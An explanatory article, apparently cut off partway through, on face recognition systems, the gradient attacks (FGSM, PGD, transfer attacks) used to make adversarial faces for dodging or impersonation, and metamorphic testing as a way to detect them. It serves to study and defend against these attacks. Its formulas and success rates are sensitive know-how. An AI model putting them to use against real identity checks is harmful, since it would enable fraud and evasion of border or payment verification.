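# Metamorphic testing and adversarial detection pipelines for face recognition systems

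## How face recognition works, how it is attacked, and what metamorphic testing is

A face recognition system compares photographs of faces to determine whether they show the same person. People use these systems to unlock phones, border agencies use them to check travellers, and payment services use them to confirm customers' identities. An adversarial face image is a photograph deliberately altered to make the system give a wrong answer. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too faint for a person to see.

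Metamorphic testing, a method from software testing, offers one way to catch these images. A tester changes a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether that effect occurs. The tester does not need to know the correct output. For a face recognition system, the tester might rotate, blur or compress a photograph slightly and check whether the system still gives the same answer. The answer usually stays the same for ordinary photographs but changes for many adversarial ones, because the adversarial perturbation relies on exact pixel values that the transformation disturbs. A detector, a component that labels an image clean or adversarial before anyone uses the recognition result, can use this difference.

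### From photograph to decision

A face recognition network needs a small square picture with one upright face in it, so a chain of earlier steps, called the front end, must first find, align, crop and resize the face in a photograph. Mahmoudifar (2026) built a typical system from existing parts and then attacked it in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku. The setup is simple enough that we can follow one photograph through most of it.

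A face recognition system first detects the face. Mahmoudifar did this with MTCNN, a cascade of three small neural networks. The first network proposes regions that might contain a face, the second refines them, and the third outputs a bounding box and the positions of facial landmarks.

Alignment then puts every face into the same pose on the page. In deployed systems, as Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe them, the software takes five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) and computes the similarity transform that best lays them over a fixed template. A similarity transform can rotate, resize and shift a picture but cannot bend it. It moves each point p of the photograph to

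p′ = c · R(θ) · p + t

where c is a scale factor, R(θ) a rotation by the angle θ, and t a shift. Five landmarks supply ten coordinates and the transform has only four free numbers, so the software takes the best overall fit. It then crops the result, commonly to 112 × 112 pixels. Mahmoudifar's crops measure 160 × 160, with a margin of 14 pixels so as not to cut the face too tightly. The step earns its place: Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a gain from 98.87% to 99.63% in the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential recognition network, when alignment follows detection.

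Alignment also largely undoes the rotations and shifts that a tampering detector might apply to a picture. If the detector rotates the whole photograph by ten degrees, the front end will rotate the face back, leaving little of the change except some blur from resampling. The effect of the transformation therefore depends on whether it is applied before or after alignment.

The network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers giving the face's position in an abstract space. Mahmoudifar's network, InceptionResnetV1, was trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of labelled face photographs, and outputs 512 numbers per face. Training teaches the network to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. No single number represents a feature such as nose length or eye colour.

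To compare two faces, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Among 400 pairs of photographs that Mahmoudifar's system had classified correctly, pairs showing the same person scored 0.607 on average, and pairs showing different people scored −0.009. The system declares two faces the same person when their score is at or above the match threshold, which Mahmoudifar set at about 0.227.

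That procedure is verification, or one-to-one comparison. For example, the system compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches a gallery of enrolled people for the closest match to an unknown face. Both tasks use the same embeddings, but a search makes many comparisons, so even a small error rate per comparison can produce false matches. If one comparison in a million wrongly produces a match, a search through a million strangers will turn up one false match on average.

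A verification system can make two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance, it judges two different people to be the same person, and in a false rejection, it judges two photographs of one person to show different people. Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. Mahmoudifar chose the threshold at which the two error rates were equal on a validation set, and on new people the system then made each mistake about 8.3% of the time. This setting is lenient, since it lets in roughly one stranger in twelve. When Mahmoudifar held false acceptances to 1%, the system recognised only 82% of genuine pairs.

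Serious applications tolerate far fewer false matches. ROC (2025), an American vendor of face recognition software, reports its results in the one-to-one tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology at a rate of one false match in a million. Two faces count as a match when the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, so allowing fewer false matches means lowering the threshold. For ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) gives thresholds of 0.76 for a false-acceptance rate of one in a thousand, 0.69 for one in ten thousand and 0.62 for one in a hundred thousand.

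A threshold is also specific to the front end that produced the scores. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined four threshold values that researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021, nominally for a false-acceptance rate of 1%. The actual rate is close to 1% on aligned crops, but between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photographs shrunk to the network's input size without alignment. Many published attack results use these thresholds with such unaligned photographs, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the front end.

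### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker can try to cause either mistake. A dodging attack, sometimes called evasion or obfuscation, stops the system from matching a person to their own images by pushing the similarity score for two photographs of that person below the threshold. An impersonation attack makes the system match one person to another by raising the score for two different people above the threshold. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) divides attacks on face recognition into the same two types.

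One line of research develops dodging as a privacy tool that people could use to perturb their own photographs before posting them, so that companies cannot index their faces. The computation is the same as for fraud, so a detector built to catch fraudsters will also catch these users.

An attack that succeeds at impersonation does not necessarily succeed at dodging. An altered photograph of Alice can score above the threshold against both Bob and Alice, since the scoring allows a face to match two people. Anyone testing a defence therefore has to measure both impersonation and dodging.

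The attacks described here change pixel values in an image file that then goes to the system, for instance through an upload form. Holding a printed photograph up to a camera or wearing a silicone mask is a different kind of attack, which engineers call a presentation attack. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish the two and add a third class, faces that a generative model has produced or partly rewritten. The international standard for testing defences against masks and printouts, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only what happens at the capture device. The first two classes overlap somewhat, since researchers have also computed perturbations that an attacker can print on glasses or stickers and wear.

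### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Most attacks start from the gradient. A neural network is a long chain of differentiable operations, so anyone who holds the network can work out, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the similarity score. Write f for the network, x for the crop under attack and r for the photograph it will be compared with. The attacker picks a quantity L to increase:

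for impersonation, L(x) = s(f(x), f(r)), where r shows the target person

for dodging, L(x) = −s(f(x), f(r)), where r shows the attacker

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step:

x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇L(x)) )

The gradient ∇L(x) holds one number per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every value moves up or down by the same amount ε, and clipping keeps the result inside the valid range. If no value may move by more than ε and L is roughly linear near x, the best available choice is to move every value by the full ε in its favourable direction, whatever the size of its gradient. An invisible change can have a large effect because a 160 × 160 colour crop contains 76,800 values, and the effects of many small changes add up.

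Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Because the network is not linear, many small steps, each corrected this way, usually work better than one large step. In a dodging attack, if r is the photograph under attack, the similarity starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the attacker has to add a little random noise before the first step.

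The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The notation ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no value in the perturbation δ exceeds ε in magnitude. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and typically nearly all of them do. What a given budget means depends on the range of pixel values. Mahmoudifar's run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.010 amounts to about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Other researchers write budgets directly as fractions of 255.

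Mahmoudifar attacked 200 same-person and 200 different-person pairs of photographs that the system had classified correctly, altering only one photograph in each pair. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| Budget ε (in brightness steps) | FGSM, dodging | FGSM, impersonation | PGD, dodging | PGD, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (about 0.3) | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
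| 0.006 (about 0.8) | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.010 (about 1.3) | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

Impersonation was easier than dodging throughout. Mahmoudifar suggests that this is because same-person pairs score further from the threshold. The average scores support this, with a typical same-person pair 0.38 above the threshold of 0.227 and a typical different-person pair only 0.24 below it. A threshold suited to border control would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

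PGD ran for seven steps of ε/7 each. These steps cannot add up to more than ε, so the attack could not overshoot and correct itself. A longer run with larger steps would probably flip more decisions. But the experiment also made the attack easier by altering the aligned crop directly, after the front end had run. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so saving would mostly erase a change of 0.3 of a level.

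Mahmoudifar's are white-box attacks, which assume access to the target model's internals. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks that access and has to get by with the system's answers, or with a different model altogether. The latter is a transfer attack: the attacker computes the perturbation on models they do hold, called surrogates, and relies on it to fool the target too. This often works, presumably because networks trained for the same job on similar faces come to depend on similar features. Using several surrogates helps to avoid a perturbation that exploits the quirks of one. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) states the dodging version compactly, as a search for the δ that minimises

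cos(f₁(x), f₁(x + δ)) + … + cos(fₘ(x), fₘ(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

over m recognition networks at once. The experiments in *Adv-TGD* (2026), which presents an impersonation attack, follow the usual arrangement, with gradients from three networks and a fourth network as the unseen target.

Transfer attacks need a larger budget than white-box attacks. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran a momentum-based relative of FGSM in the same three-against-one arrangement. They resized whole photographs, which makes such attacks look stronger than they are. Dodging succeeded 3.2% of the time at a budget of 8 brightness steps, 59.6% at 16 and 96.3% at 32. Mahmoudifar's white-box PGD reached 49.5% with a budget of only 1.3 steps. The networks, photographs and thresholds differ, so the ratio between the budgets is only a rough guide, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

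An attacker's knowledge of the recogniser is separate from their knowledge of the defence. Kilany and Mahfouz count knowledge of the defence as part of white-box access, but many experiments labelled white-box give the attacker the recogniser's gradients and ignore the detector when computing the attack. It is clearer to reserve the term "adaptive attack" for one designed with knowledge of the defence to defeat both the recogniser and the detector.

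### Testing a program without knowing the answer

Testers normally run a program on an input and compare its output with the correct one. The source of the correct output, such as a table, a formula or a person, is called an oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define the oracle problem as the situation in which no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources.

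Few testers checking a program that computes sin x to a hundred digits would know the correct digits of sin 1.234. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

The equation sin(π − x) = sin x is a metamorphic relation, meaning a statement of how the output should change, or whether it should stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. The original input, 1.234, is the source input, and the transformed one, π − 1.234, is the follow-up input. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because a broken program that returns zero for every input would also pass.

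Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, partly because they were dissatisfied that testers usually set aside tests that passed. They proposed assuming that the program was faulty anyway and building new tests from the old ones. One of their examples is a program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, with a planted mistake that makes it skip an element. Asked for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly answers position 6. If that is right, then 18 must be at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but the program fails to find either when the tester searches for them.

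Another example, a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, has no practical oracle, because checking that no shorter route exists would be as hard as the original problem. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. For any stop C along the reported route, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. Chen and colleagues intended such checks for software in daily use as well as software under development. A detector for adversarial images would have to run during daily use.

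Image recognition suffers badly from the oracle problem. In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) point out that a classifier accepts any image, that labelling enough images by hand is expensive, and that even an obvious misclassification does not prove a bug, since nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. They therefore used relations that must hold exactly. For one type of classifier, they proved that shuffling the pixels in the same way in all training and test images, then retraining, must leave every score unchanged. Any change larger than a rounding error means the code has a bug. Their relations exposed 71% of the bugs they planted in two image classifiers.

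### From a faulty program to an altered photograph

If a face recognition network is good, rotating a photograph by two degrees should barely change the embedding, but no theorem guarantees that the embedding stays the same. A test therefore has to measure the change and compare it with a limit. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a running system that steers a self-driving vehicle. Flipping the camera image left to right should change the sign of the steering angle. The monitor flips each incoming frame, runs the network a second time and measures how far the new angle is from the negative of the old one. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit that the researchers derived from normal driving.

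Dwarakanath and colleagues treat a violated relation as proof of a fault in the program. Ayerdi and colleagues take it to mean that the network's output has become unreliable, whether because of fog on the road or bad training data, and the monitor cannot distinguish between these causes. They also warn that a transformation must produce images that could plausibly occur in use, because otherwise the relation fails for irrelevant reasons.

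Using metamorphic testing to detect adversarial images depends on treating the model as correct and attributing inconsistent outputs to the input, whereas software testers attribute them to the program. Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, describe running an image classifier on an image and a transformed copy, trusting the image if the two predictions agree, and concluding that someone has altered it if they differ.

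The same violation supports both readings, so something beyond the relation has to justify the choice between them. Mekala and colleagues offer a hypothesis: a well-trained model tolerates small transformations of ordinary images, while a perturbation computed for one exact arrangement of pixels may not survive being moved. For faces, one can put this as a stability score, which measures how much the output moves when the input is transformed. With a transformation T, a simple version is

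1 − s(f(x), f(T(x)))

which is zero when the embedding does not move at all and grows as it moves further.

The inference can fail in both directions. A blurred, badly lit or half-turned face may produce an unstable embedding without any attack. A stable answer may also be wrong, just as the program that always returns zero passes the sine test. Nothing in the mathematics prevents an attacker from finding a perturbation that makes Alice match Bob both before and after the rotation. Whether adversarial faces are less stable than clean ones is therefore an empirical question about particular attacks, which has to be settled by counting errors.

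### Missed attacks and false alarms

A detector makes two kinds of error of its own, separate from those of the recogniser behind it.

| Rate | Component | What goes wrong | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | Recogniser | Two different people match | different-person comparisons |
| False-rejection rate | Recogniser | One person fails to match themselves | same-person comparisons |
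| Missed-attack rate | Detector | An adversarial image passes as clean | adversarial images |
| False-alarm rate | Detector | A clean image triggers the detector | clean images |

When the detector and the recogniser work together, their errors interact. For an honest user, a false alarm by the detector has the same effect as a false rejection by the recogniser, since both keep the gate shut. A missed attack does harm only if the image also fools the recogniser, and many adversarial images do not. A study that counts failed attacks among its adversarial images therefore does not measure the danger to the system.

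ISO/IEC biometric standards call the missed-attack rate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is the proportion of attacks that a detector wrongly classes as genuine. They call the false-alarm rate the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the proportion of genuine attempts that it wrongly classes as attacks. The definitions cover attacks such as masks and printouts, so researchers who report APCER for altered image files are using the term outside its standard definition.

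Anyone who borrows APCER should also borrow the rule that it applies to one kind of attack at a time, never to a mixture. The standard illustrates the reason with two systems that each face ten kinds of attack, with a hundred attempts of each kind. The first detects 90% of all attempts, catching nine kinds every time and the tenth never. The second detects 85% of every kind. In a security analysis the first system is worse despite its better average, because an attacker who learns of the tenth kind can get through every time. The standard also warns that error rates measured on one set of attacks cannot be assumed to hold for another. New kinds of attack are easier to create with image files, where changing a line in the definition of L is enough, than with masks, which require materials and craft.

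## Metamorphic relations as tests of a face recognition system

Before a face recognition system goes into use, its testers choose the photographs and can trust them. If a harmless change to one of these photographs changes the system's answer, the system is at fault. A detector that runs after the system is in use has to work with photographs that other people chose and that can't be assumed trustworthy.

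Take a photograph x of Alice, a second photograph r of her, and a photograph z of somebody else. Let T be a transformation that leaves Alice recognisable, such as dimming the picture slightly, and let τ be the match threshold. Two relations should then hold:

s(f(T(x)), f(r)) ≥ τ (the transformed photograph still matches Alice)

s(f(T(x)), f(z)) < τ (it still matches nobody else)

Here x is the source input and T(x) is the follow-up input. The tester uses only pairs that the system judged correctly before the transformation, so that any new error comes from T. A violation of the first relation is a false rejection, and a violation of the second is a false acceptance. A tester needs both relations, because a system that gave every face the same embedding would satisfy the first.

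These relations require labels that identify which photographs show the same person. A simpler version works on any set of unlabelled face photographs, because it compares each photograph with its own transformed copy and checks whether s(f(x), f(T(x))) ≥ τ.

### When a change in score counts as a violation

The tester has to decide how far the similarity score may move. The simplest rule counts a violation only when the match decision changes. This reflects what users experience, but the result depends heavily on the pair's starting score. In Mahmoudifar's system, the score of a typical same-person pair can drop by 0.38 without a violation, while a pair that starts only 0.01 above the threshold fails after a drop of 0.02.

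The alternative is to limit the movement itself:

|s(f(T(x)), f(r)) − s(f(x), f(r))| ≤ δ

No theory gives a value for the tolerance δ. A tester can apply T to a few thousand ordinary photographs, measure how much the scores change, and choose δ so that only 1% of the changes exceed it. This δ can be used to identify unusual photographs and to check whether the next version of the system is less stable than the current one. It cannot show whether the current version is good, because 1% of its photographs violate the relation by construction. To judge the whole system, the tester needs a limit set independently of these measurements, for instance one based on the match threshold at the false-acceptance rate required for deployment.

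### Datamorphic testing of four face recognition systems

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, built a general method on such relations and tried it on faces. They call a transformation that makes new test inputs from old ones a datamorphism. A metamorphism is a metamorphic relation stated in terms of these transformations, for example

FaceOf(x) = FaceOf(AddGlasses(x))

The tester first lists the conditions in which the system will operate and divides them into normal and abnormal. At an automated passport gate, the normal condition is a traveller without glasses or make-up whose passport photograph is recent, whatever their age, sex or ethnic background. Photographs of such travellers become the source inputs. Abnormal conditions include glasses, make-up, dyed hair, an old passport photograph and dust on the camera lens. Each condition that software can imitate becomes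 a transformation, and the tester has to collect real photographs of the rest.

Zhu and colleagues took 200 photographs of different people from the public collection CelebA. They applied thirteen edits to each one with AttGAN, a generative network that edits facial attributes, which produced 2,600 follow-up images. The edits did not include make-up, although it appears in their illustrations of the method, and the only age edit made people look younger. They then used four systems to score the similarity between each edited photograph and its original from 0 to 100. These were the online services of Tencent, Baidu and Face++, and SeetaFace, an open-source program that they ran on their own computer. They counted a score below 80 as a violation of the relation.

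The table gives the average scores. For comparison, the last row gives averages for unedited photographs of the same person, from a second collection with 13 pictures of each of 200 people.

| Edit | Tencent | Baidu | Face++ | SeetaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 99.2 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 80.1 |
| Fringe added | 99.6 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 81.2 |
| Black hair | 99.9 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair | 99.9 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 81.4 |
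| Brown hair | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 99.7 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 67.9 |
| Glasses | 99.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 73.8 |
| Apparent sex changed | 99.5 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 72.3 |
| Mouth slightly open | 100.0 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 88.6 |
| Moustache added or removed | 99.9 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 79.0 |
| Beard added or removed | 99.9 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Pale skin | 99.5 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 76.9 |
| Younger | 100.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 | 79.2 |
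| All edits | 99.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 80.3 |
| Different real photographs | 96.4 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 63.6 |

Changing hair to brown affected the scores least. Bushy eyebrows, glasses and a change of apparent sex were among the most disruptive edits, though the order varied between systems. SeetaFace averaged below 80 on six of the thirteen edits, while no other system averaged below 80 on any. Individual violations can occur even when the average is high. Tencent's service averaged 99.2 on images edited to make people bald, but scored one of them 74.

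Each supplier defines its own scale, so a fixed limit of 80 cannot show that SeetaFace is the least robust. SeetaFace averaged only 63.6 on pairs of genuine photographs of the same person, so a typical such pair would fail this test too. A fairer test would set each system's limit from its own scores for same-person and different-person pairs. Zhu and colleagues tested only the first relation because they did not score pairs of different people, so their results cannot distinguish a robust system from one that gives every pair a high score.

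Every system also scored the edited photographs higher than a second real photograph of the same person. This is expected, because an edited copy keeps the pose, lighting and camera of its source, but it makes these edits a milder test than ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues argue that edited photographs can stand in for real ones because the two sets of averages correlate at 0.99. That correlation comes from only four systems, and is high mostly because Tencent scored far above SeetaFace in both sets. The two systems in the middle changed order, with Baidu ahead on edited photographs and Face++ ahead on real ones.

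Tencent returned no score for 85 edited images, Baidu for 20, Face++ for 12 and SeetaFace for 143. Either the system found no face or the connection timed out, and Zhu and colleagues left these cases out of the averages. SeetaFace ran locally, so timeouts probably do not explain its 143 missing scores. A traveller at a gate would be rejected if the system could not find their face, just as they would be for a low score.

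Rewriting this test code for every project is tedious. Zhu, Bayley and colleagues (2019) present Morphy, a tool that automates the work. The tester supplies short Java methods that create source inputs, transform them, run the system and check the relations. Morphy records where each test input came from and which relations it passed, and it can replay a whole session on the next version of the system. It can also apply transformations in sequence, such as glasses followed by blond hair. With 200 photographs and thirteen edits, applying one edit to each photograph gives 2,600 images, and applying two in sequence gives 33,800, if different orders and repeated edits are counted.

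### RobFace: a stored suite in place of a search

Edits of this kind show how a system handles everyday variation, but they aren't designed to be as damaging as possible. Testers usually search for damaging changes by attacking each system separately. *RobFR* (2020) benchmarks such attacks on 15 face recognition models, and *FACESEC* (2021) reports digital and physically realisable attacks on five systems. These searches take hours, and the strongest need the system's gradients, which a commercial supplier may not share.

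In *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, Zhang and Sun (2025) do the searching once and store the results in a suite called RobFace, which is in effect a set of transfer attacks. It covers eight kinds of change: perturbations limited per pixel value, perturbations limited in total size, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose.

They built the suite separately for each kind of change. For glasses, they started with 6,000 pairs of photographs and put synthetic glasses on one face in each pair, covering at most 5% of the image. They then used the gradients of a single ArcFace network to adjust the glasses over 100 steps, pushing the network towards the wrong answer. They kept a version only when it pushed the network further than every earlier one. Each pair therefore yielded a series of images ranging from nearly harmless to highly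 damaging, with about 600,000 candidates in total.

Most of these candidates are redundant, so a genetic algorithm chose a small subset. Zhang and Sun had measured the robustness of five recognition systems with PGD, an iterative gradient attack. The algorithm selected images on which the five systems' pass rates correlated with their PGD results. It also favoured images that fool many systems and subsets that produce a wide spread of scores across the systems. For glasses, 2,334 test cases remained.

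Using the suite takes no search. The tester runs the system once on each altered pair x′ and computes

r = 1 − P(h(x′) ≠ y)

where h(x′) is the system's decision, match or no match, and y is the correct one. A score of 1 means that no alteration in the set produced an error. Because the formula uses the correct answer, this is strictly a labelled test. It coincides with the metamorphic relation wherever the system judged the original pair correctly. The system needs to return only its decision, so the test also works on a black box.

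Across nine systems, the correlation between RobFace scores and PGD results was 0.99 for masks, lighting, age and pose, 0.97 for lens distortion and for perturbations limited in total size, 0.92 for perturbations limited per pixel value, and 0.90 for glasses. Five of the nine systems had been used to select the images, so the results on the other four matter more. The correlation on those averaged 0.95, which is encouraging but comes from a small sample. Scores can also correlate strongly with the PGD results and still be too high or too low. For lighting, RobFace ranked the systems correctly, but its scores differed visibly from the PGD results. The suite is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to predicting how often an attack on one of them will succeed.

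For FaceNet, one kind of change took 25 seconds on average, compared with almost three hours for PGD. The speedup ranged from about 50 to more than 400 times across the nine systems, and Zhang and Sun put it at around 200. These times exclude construction, which took roughly ten hours of computing for each kind of change but is needed only once.

The results are also evidence against summarizing a system's robustness in a single figure. One system, an AttentionNet, was among the most robust to changes of pose but among the least robust to glasses.

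Developers may be tempted to train on a public suite. Zhang and Sun tried this with the same AttentionNet, and its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. When they reran the selection with a new random seed, the retrained system scored 0.52 on the new subset. They attribute the remaining gain to a real improvement, since training on adversarial images is a known defence. But part of it may come from familiarity with this kind of image, because a new seed changes which candidates the algorithm selects but not how they were made.

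### Make-up and deepfake detectors

Metamorphic testers have also used make-up to test deepfake detectors, which judge whether a face is genuine or computer-generated but do not identify the person. In *Metamorphic Testing-based Adversarial Attack to Fool Deepfake Detectors*, Lim, Kuan and colleagues (2022) use the relation that adding make-up should not change the detector's verdict. Their program locates 68 landmarks on the face, paints coloured polygons for eyeliner, eyeshadow, blush and lipstick, and blurs most of them to blend them in.

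They applied this to two detectors trained on fakes made by one method, Face2Face. On a test set of half genuine and half Face2Face images, where guessing gives 50%, MesoInception-4's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 52.7%. TwoStreamNet's fell from 99.6% to 55.5%, or from 98.5% to 74.2% after training on far more images. The paper's summary gives the loss as up to 30%, which understates the two larger falls. The errors were almost entirely fakes accepted as genuine. MesoInception-4 caught 74% of the fakes without make-up and 5% with it, while it still accepted nearly all the genuine faces.

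Because painted polygons are not real make-up, Lim and colleagues also collected 505 fakes of people who were already wearing make-up. The detectors caught 48% and 32% of them, which the researchers take as confirmation that make-up makes fakes harder to detect. But these fakes came from four methods, and both detectors miss most fakes from three of the four even without make-up. For an even mix of the four without added make-up, the detection rates would be about 29% and 22%. The check therefore provides no evidence that natural make-up has this effect.

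A companion study, *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing* (Pu, Kuan and colleagues, 2022), gives more reason for doubt. It tested MesoInception-4 with different amounts and placements of make-up. Light make-up harmed the detector's performance more than heavy make-up. Blush alone or eye make-up alone lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points, whereas lipstick alone lowered it from 86% to 55% on men and from 90% to 62% on women. Face2Face transfers facial expressions, which alters the mouth in particular. Painting and blurring the lips may cover the traces of forgery that the detector looks for. If so, accuracy fell because the transformation removed the evidence rather than because the detector misread the make-up.

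### When a relation is invalid for faces

The same problem arises in face recognition when a transformation removes the information that identifies a person. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give the general condition for systems that search for similar images. A transformation must be strong enough to expose a weakness but keep the image in its category, because otherwise the failure can't be attributed to the model. Their categories are kinds of object, so a photo of a dog stays in its category when it is blurred. In face recognition the category is a single person, and a transformation can easily produce an image that is still clearly a face but no longer clearly that person's.

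Hair colour is a safe case because dyeing it doesn't change a person's identity. Dark glasses and masks hide part of the face, so some loss of similarity is correct. AttGAN's change of apparent sex is harder to justify because it is meant to alter features that distinguish one person from another, and a system that scores the result lower may be correct. Generative edits can also introduce flaws. De Silva and colleagues found that images from generative adversarial networks, the family that includes AttGAN, were among the least realistic in their comparison.

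Whether a metamorphic relation is valid also depends on where the system is used. Zhu and colleagues note that adding glasses is not a meaningful test for passport control, where travellers must remove anything that obscures the face. The same relation is essential for testing face recognition on a phone.

This problem affects the first relation more than the second. If someone blurs Alice's photograph beyond recognition, a failure to match it to her violates the first relation but does not reveal a fault in the system. A match with a stranger would still be a fault, because nothing in the picture supports it. The second relation can therefore be tested with much harsher transformations, as long as they do not make Alice look like someone else.

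In *HOMRS*, Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021) list the usual ways to check validity: asking people, measuring the distance from the original image, or training a second model to recognise plausible inputs. They object that each method checks one image at a time against a fixed cut-off, which reveals little about the transformation as a whole. Distance is a poor guide for faces because dimming a photograph changes every pixel but leaves the person recognisable, while a small patch over the eyes changes few pixels but may hide much of what identifies them. Chains of transformations need their own check, since a face may stay recognisable with glasses, blur or darkness alone but not with all three together.

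Zhu and colleagues accepted their edited photographs as valid because the four systems gave them high scores. This reasoning is circular because it relies on the systems being tested to validate the test. It would be sounder to ask people whether the original and edited photographs show the same person, or to photograph volunteers with and without real glasses and check whether the scores change as they do with synthetic glasses.

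Even when the relations are valid, a pass shows only that the system's answers were consistent on the images tried. The tester has already set aside the pairs that the system got wrong, so a system can pass and still have a poor error rate on ordinary photographs. If 2,600 independent tests produced no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about one in 870, at 95% confidence. The bound would be weaker if the 2,600 tests came from making thirteen edits for each of 200 people, because those tests are not independent. False matches that occur at a rate of one in a million would almost certainly not show up in a test of this size.

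Passing tests on arbitrarily chosen changes is also weak evidence that a system will withstand deliberately chosen ones. When Zhang and Sun replaced the glasses they had found by search with randomly sampled ones, the correlation with PGD fell from 0.90 to 0.19, and systems of very different robustness received the same score. For a detector that relies on the same relation, tests on trusted photographs can estimate the false-alarm rate but not the missed-attack rate, which depends on how adversarial face images respond to the transformation.

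## Detecting an altered image by rotating, shearing, scaling or shifting it

Mekala and colleagues measured both error rates for a detector built on metamorphic relations, but they tested it on pictures of ships, aircraft and other maritime objects rather than faces. Their classifier chooses among 15 labels and gives each a probability, which they call its confidence. A face recognition network has no fixed list of labels, so later detectors for faces compare embeddings instead.

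The four transformations are all affine, meaning they keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. An affine transformation moves each point p of the picture to A · p + t, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix and t is a shift. Shear slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to the row's height in the picture, which turns a rectangle into a parallelogram. Unlike the other three, a shear would partly survive face alignment, because the similarity transform used for alignment cannot turn a parallelogram back into a rectangle.

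### Sixty comparisons for one image

Mekala and colleagues found that comparing the outputs for an image and one transformed copy was not reliable enough. For each kind of transformation, their detector therefore makes 60 copies of the image, each transformed a little more strongly than the last.

1. Take a set of clean images and transform each at 60 increasing strengths. At each strength k, measure how far the confidence in the image's original label moves, and compute the mean Mₖ and standard deviation Sₖ of these changes.
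2. Classify the image under test, and note the winning label and its confidence v.
3. Transform the image at strength k, classify the copy, and note the confidence vₖ in the same label, even if another label now wins.
4. Compare the change with the threshold for that strength. The comparison fails if |v − vₖ| > Mₖ + 1.5 · Sₖ.
5. Do this at all 60 strengths, and flag the image as adversarial if any comparison fails.

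Setting the thresholds takes no adversarial images, although Mekala and colleagues used some to check that the two groups responded differently.

The researchers rotated the image by 0.5° to 30° in steps of 0.5°, and sheared it by 1° to about 54° in steps of 0.9°. They shifted it sideways and vertically, starting at 5% of its width and height and increasing by 2% each time. The description of scaling is less clear. Lowering the scale from 1 in steps of 0.05 would shrink the image to nothing at the twentieth step, so they presumably divided its size by a factor that rose from 1.05 to 4.

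In one example, the classifier labelled an adversarial image "submarine" with about 73% confidence. Rotating the image by half a degree, which moves the edges of a 224-pixel picture by about one pixel, lowered its confidence in "submarine" to about 13% and changed the label to "carrier ship".

### Results on maritime images

The US Navy partly funded the work, which explains why the 15 classes of object include lighthouses, container ships, submarines, airliners, parachutes and missiles. Mekala and colleagues took about 11,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and used them to retrain a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of image recognition network. They also trained it on transformed copies so that it would tolerate such changes. The network reached 93% accuracy on validation images.

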